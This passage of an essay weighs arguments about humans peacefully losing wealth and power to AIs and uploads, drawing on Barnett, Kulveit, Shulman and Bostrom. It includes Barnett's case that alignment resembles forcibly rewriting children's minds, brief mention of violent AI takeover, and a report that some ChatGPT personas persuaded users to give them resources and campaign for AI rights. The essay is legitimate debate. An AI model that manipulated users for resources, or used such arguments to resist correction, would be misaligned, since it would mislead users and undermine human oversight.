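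Biological humans can also take some consolation from Hanson's argument, because people don't usually mind when their descendants own more than they do. But he later estimated that most uploads would be copies of about a thousand people, or one in every 8 million, so nearly everyone else would have no descendants among them. The uploads would be their heirs only in the loose sense that other people's children are. That may be enough for someone who cares about humanity's future, but not for someone who cares about her own family.

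### Barnett's case for a peaceful decline

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, where Guive Assadi works, goes further. He thinks it could be morally good, or at least neutral, for humans to lose relative wealth, prestige and authority through lawful trade and politics while continuing to live well. He calls this peaceful disempowerment and distinguishes it from violent disempowerment, in which AIs take power by force or leave humans destitute.

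His main argument compares AIs with children. Parents let a child grow up, become free and perhaps become powerful, even though the child may want different things from life than they do. If an AI has the mental capacities that earn a human adult her freedom, Barnett sees no good reason to refuse it the same freedom because it runs on silicon. He also asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer children to serve them, and who forcibly rewrite the mind of any child who develops other wishes. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks much work on AI alignment aims at something similar. (He adds a practical argument that free AIs would have less reason to rebel.)

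He doesn't propose freeing every AI at once. He accepts that people know far more about how children turn out than about how AIs will, and that the law should restrict AIs that prove dangerous. He also thinks it would be bad if many humans became destitute, but expects dividends, welfare, family support and charity to prevent that.

Barnett's strongest point is that nobody experiences a group's share of wealth. Many aristocrats invested in industry and did well while their class declined, and an aristocrat who had blocked industrialisation to protect his class would have made himself and his grandchildren poorer. Likewise, a healthy, safe and rich human does not become worse off merely because humans hold a smaller share. The best reply is that only a group can achieve some things. No single person decides the far future, but humans together might, and they could lose that ability without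 any individual noticing.

The comparison with children is less convincing. Children inherit a human mind, so parents can be fairly confident that their children will care about friendship, beauty and other people's pain. Barnett answers that advanced AIs will probably have rich and varied goals rather than an obsession with paperclips. But a goal can be complex and still have no value to anyone else. He also argues that AIs may well be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, so it probably does something useful that a capable AI would also need. This is a reasonable guess, though evolution may have used consciousness to achieve what engineers can achieve without it.

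One critic asked Barnett whether his view amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, jokingly asked for all of Barnett's stuff. The critic overlooked Barnett's limits on how AIs may gain power, but the question raises a real difficulty, because anyone can become content with losing by deciding to value the winner's happiness. Barnett needs reasons to value the AIs' happiness that would hold even if the AIs had lost.

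His example of engineered children also leaves humans the option of not creating such minds. Suppressing a being's wishes may be cruel, but declining to create it wrongs nobody, at least if duties are owed only to people who exist. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the awkward consequences of this kind of view. It would also imply that people today have no duty to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Few people accept that, but many would accept a milder view that gives existing people some priority. On either view, humans have far more freedom to protect their share before they create digital minds than afterwards.

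### Loyalty, doubt and control

Those who would resist even a peaceful decline have three main arguments, the simplest of which is loyalty. A mother may feed her own child first without believing that other children matter less, and governments spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Humans could favour one another in the same way. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people have used such reasoning to defend racial oppression, and that loyalty based on shared lives might include digital minds. A person may have closer ties to the AI she works with every day than to a stranger on another continent. Loyalty to existing people also supports giving them secure and ample wealth, which need not be a large share of the total.

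Doubt about consciousness is a stronger argument, because if digital minds feel nothing, then 90 per cent of the world's wealth might benefit nobody. The doubt is weakest for uploads, which would have the same functional organisation as a human brain. Shulman and Bostrom cite a principle that beings with the same functions and experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. But the principle leaves open whether an upload has the same experience. The doubt is greater for AIs built from scratch, though views that base moral claims on having preferences may not require consciousness.

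This doubt can justify only so much, because there would be so many digital minds. If each counts in proportion to its chance of being conscious, 8 trillion of them outweigh 8 billion humans unless that chance is below one in a thousand. Even 10 per cent of wealth would be more than an equal share for humans unless the chance was below about 0.9 per cent. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure that digital minds aren't conscious. Uncertainty is a better reason for humans to delay giving up wealth, because they could share more later if they learned that digital minds were conscious, but might be unable to recover what they had given up if they learned that they weren't.

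This asymmetry matters more in the argument from human control. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, argues that people could still become much wiser, individually and together. If a wiser humanity later chose to hand over the future, that would be very different from losing it to competition now. He adds that most people want their children to inherit the world, so replacing humanity would require force or trickery. He also warns against mistaking persuasion for moral insight. Some ChatGPT personas have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and more capable systems will be more persuasive.

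Kulveit and Barnett disagree less than it first appears, because Kulveit objects to the replacement of humanity, while Barnett defends a future in which humans survive and prosper. Kulveit accepts that some form of succession might one day be desirable, but he denies that the forms likely to happen by default are good. His essay mostly explains why people find succession attractive, for instance because it lets AI developers see themselves as heroes. Such an explanation might apply to Barnett, whose company serves AI labs, but it cannot show that he is wrong.

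Waiting for a wiser humanity also has drawbacks. Digital minds that already existed would have to wait too, perhaps as property, and a few powerful people might control the world in the meantime. Human control is most valuable if humans use it to deliberate, and they could fail to do that even if they held 99 per cent of all wealth.

### Dividing a very large future

People who value wealth differently could strike a bargain. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being would consider the third option 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as owning everything, because growth would make even 0.01 per cent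 enormous. For example, 0.01 per cent of 20 billion galaxies is 2 million galaxies. The bargain would be worst for someone who values every galaxy equally and trusts only humans to use it well.

Humans would need the bargain to last after digital minds vastly outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to uphold it. They compare this to protecting other minorities that are expensive to support, including the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But minds designed to favour human privileges are uncomfortably similar to Barnett's engineered children. Most people accept parents teaching their children to respect their elders because the children can later reject the lesson, whereas a digital mind designed to approve of the human share might never be able to change its view.
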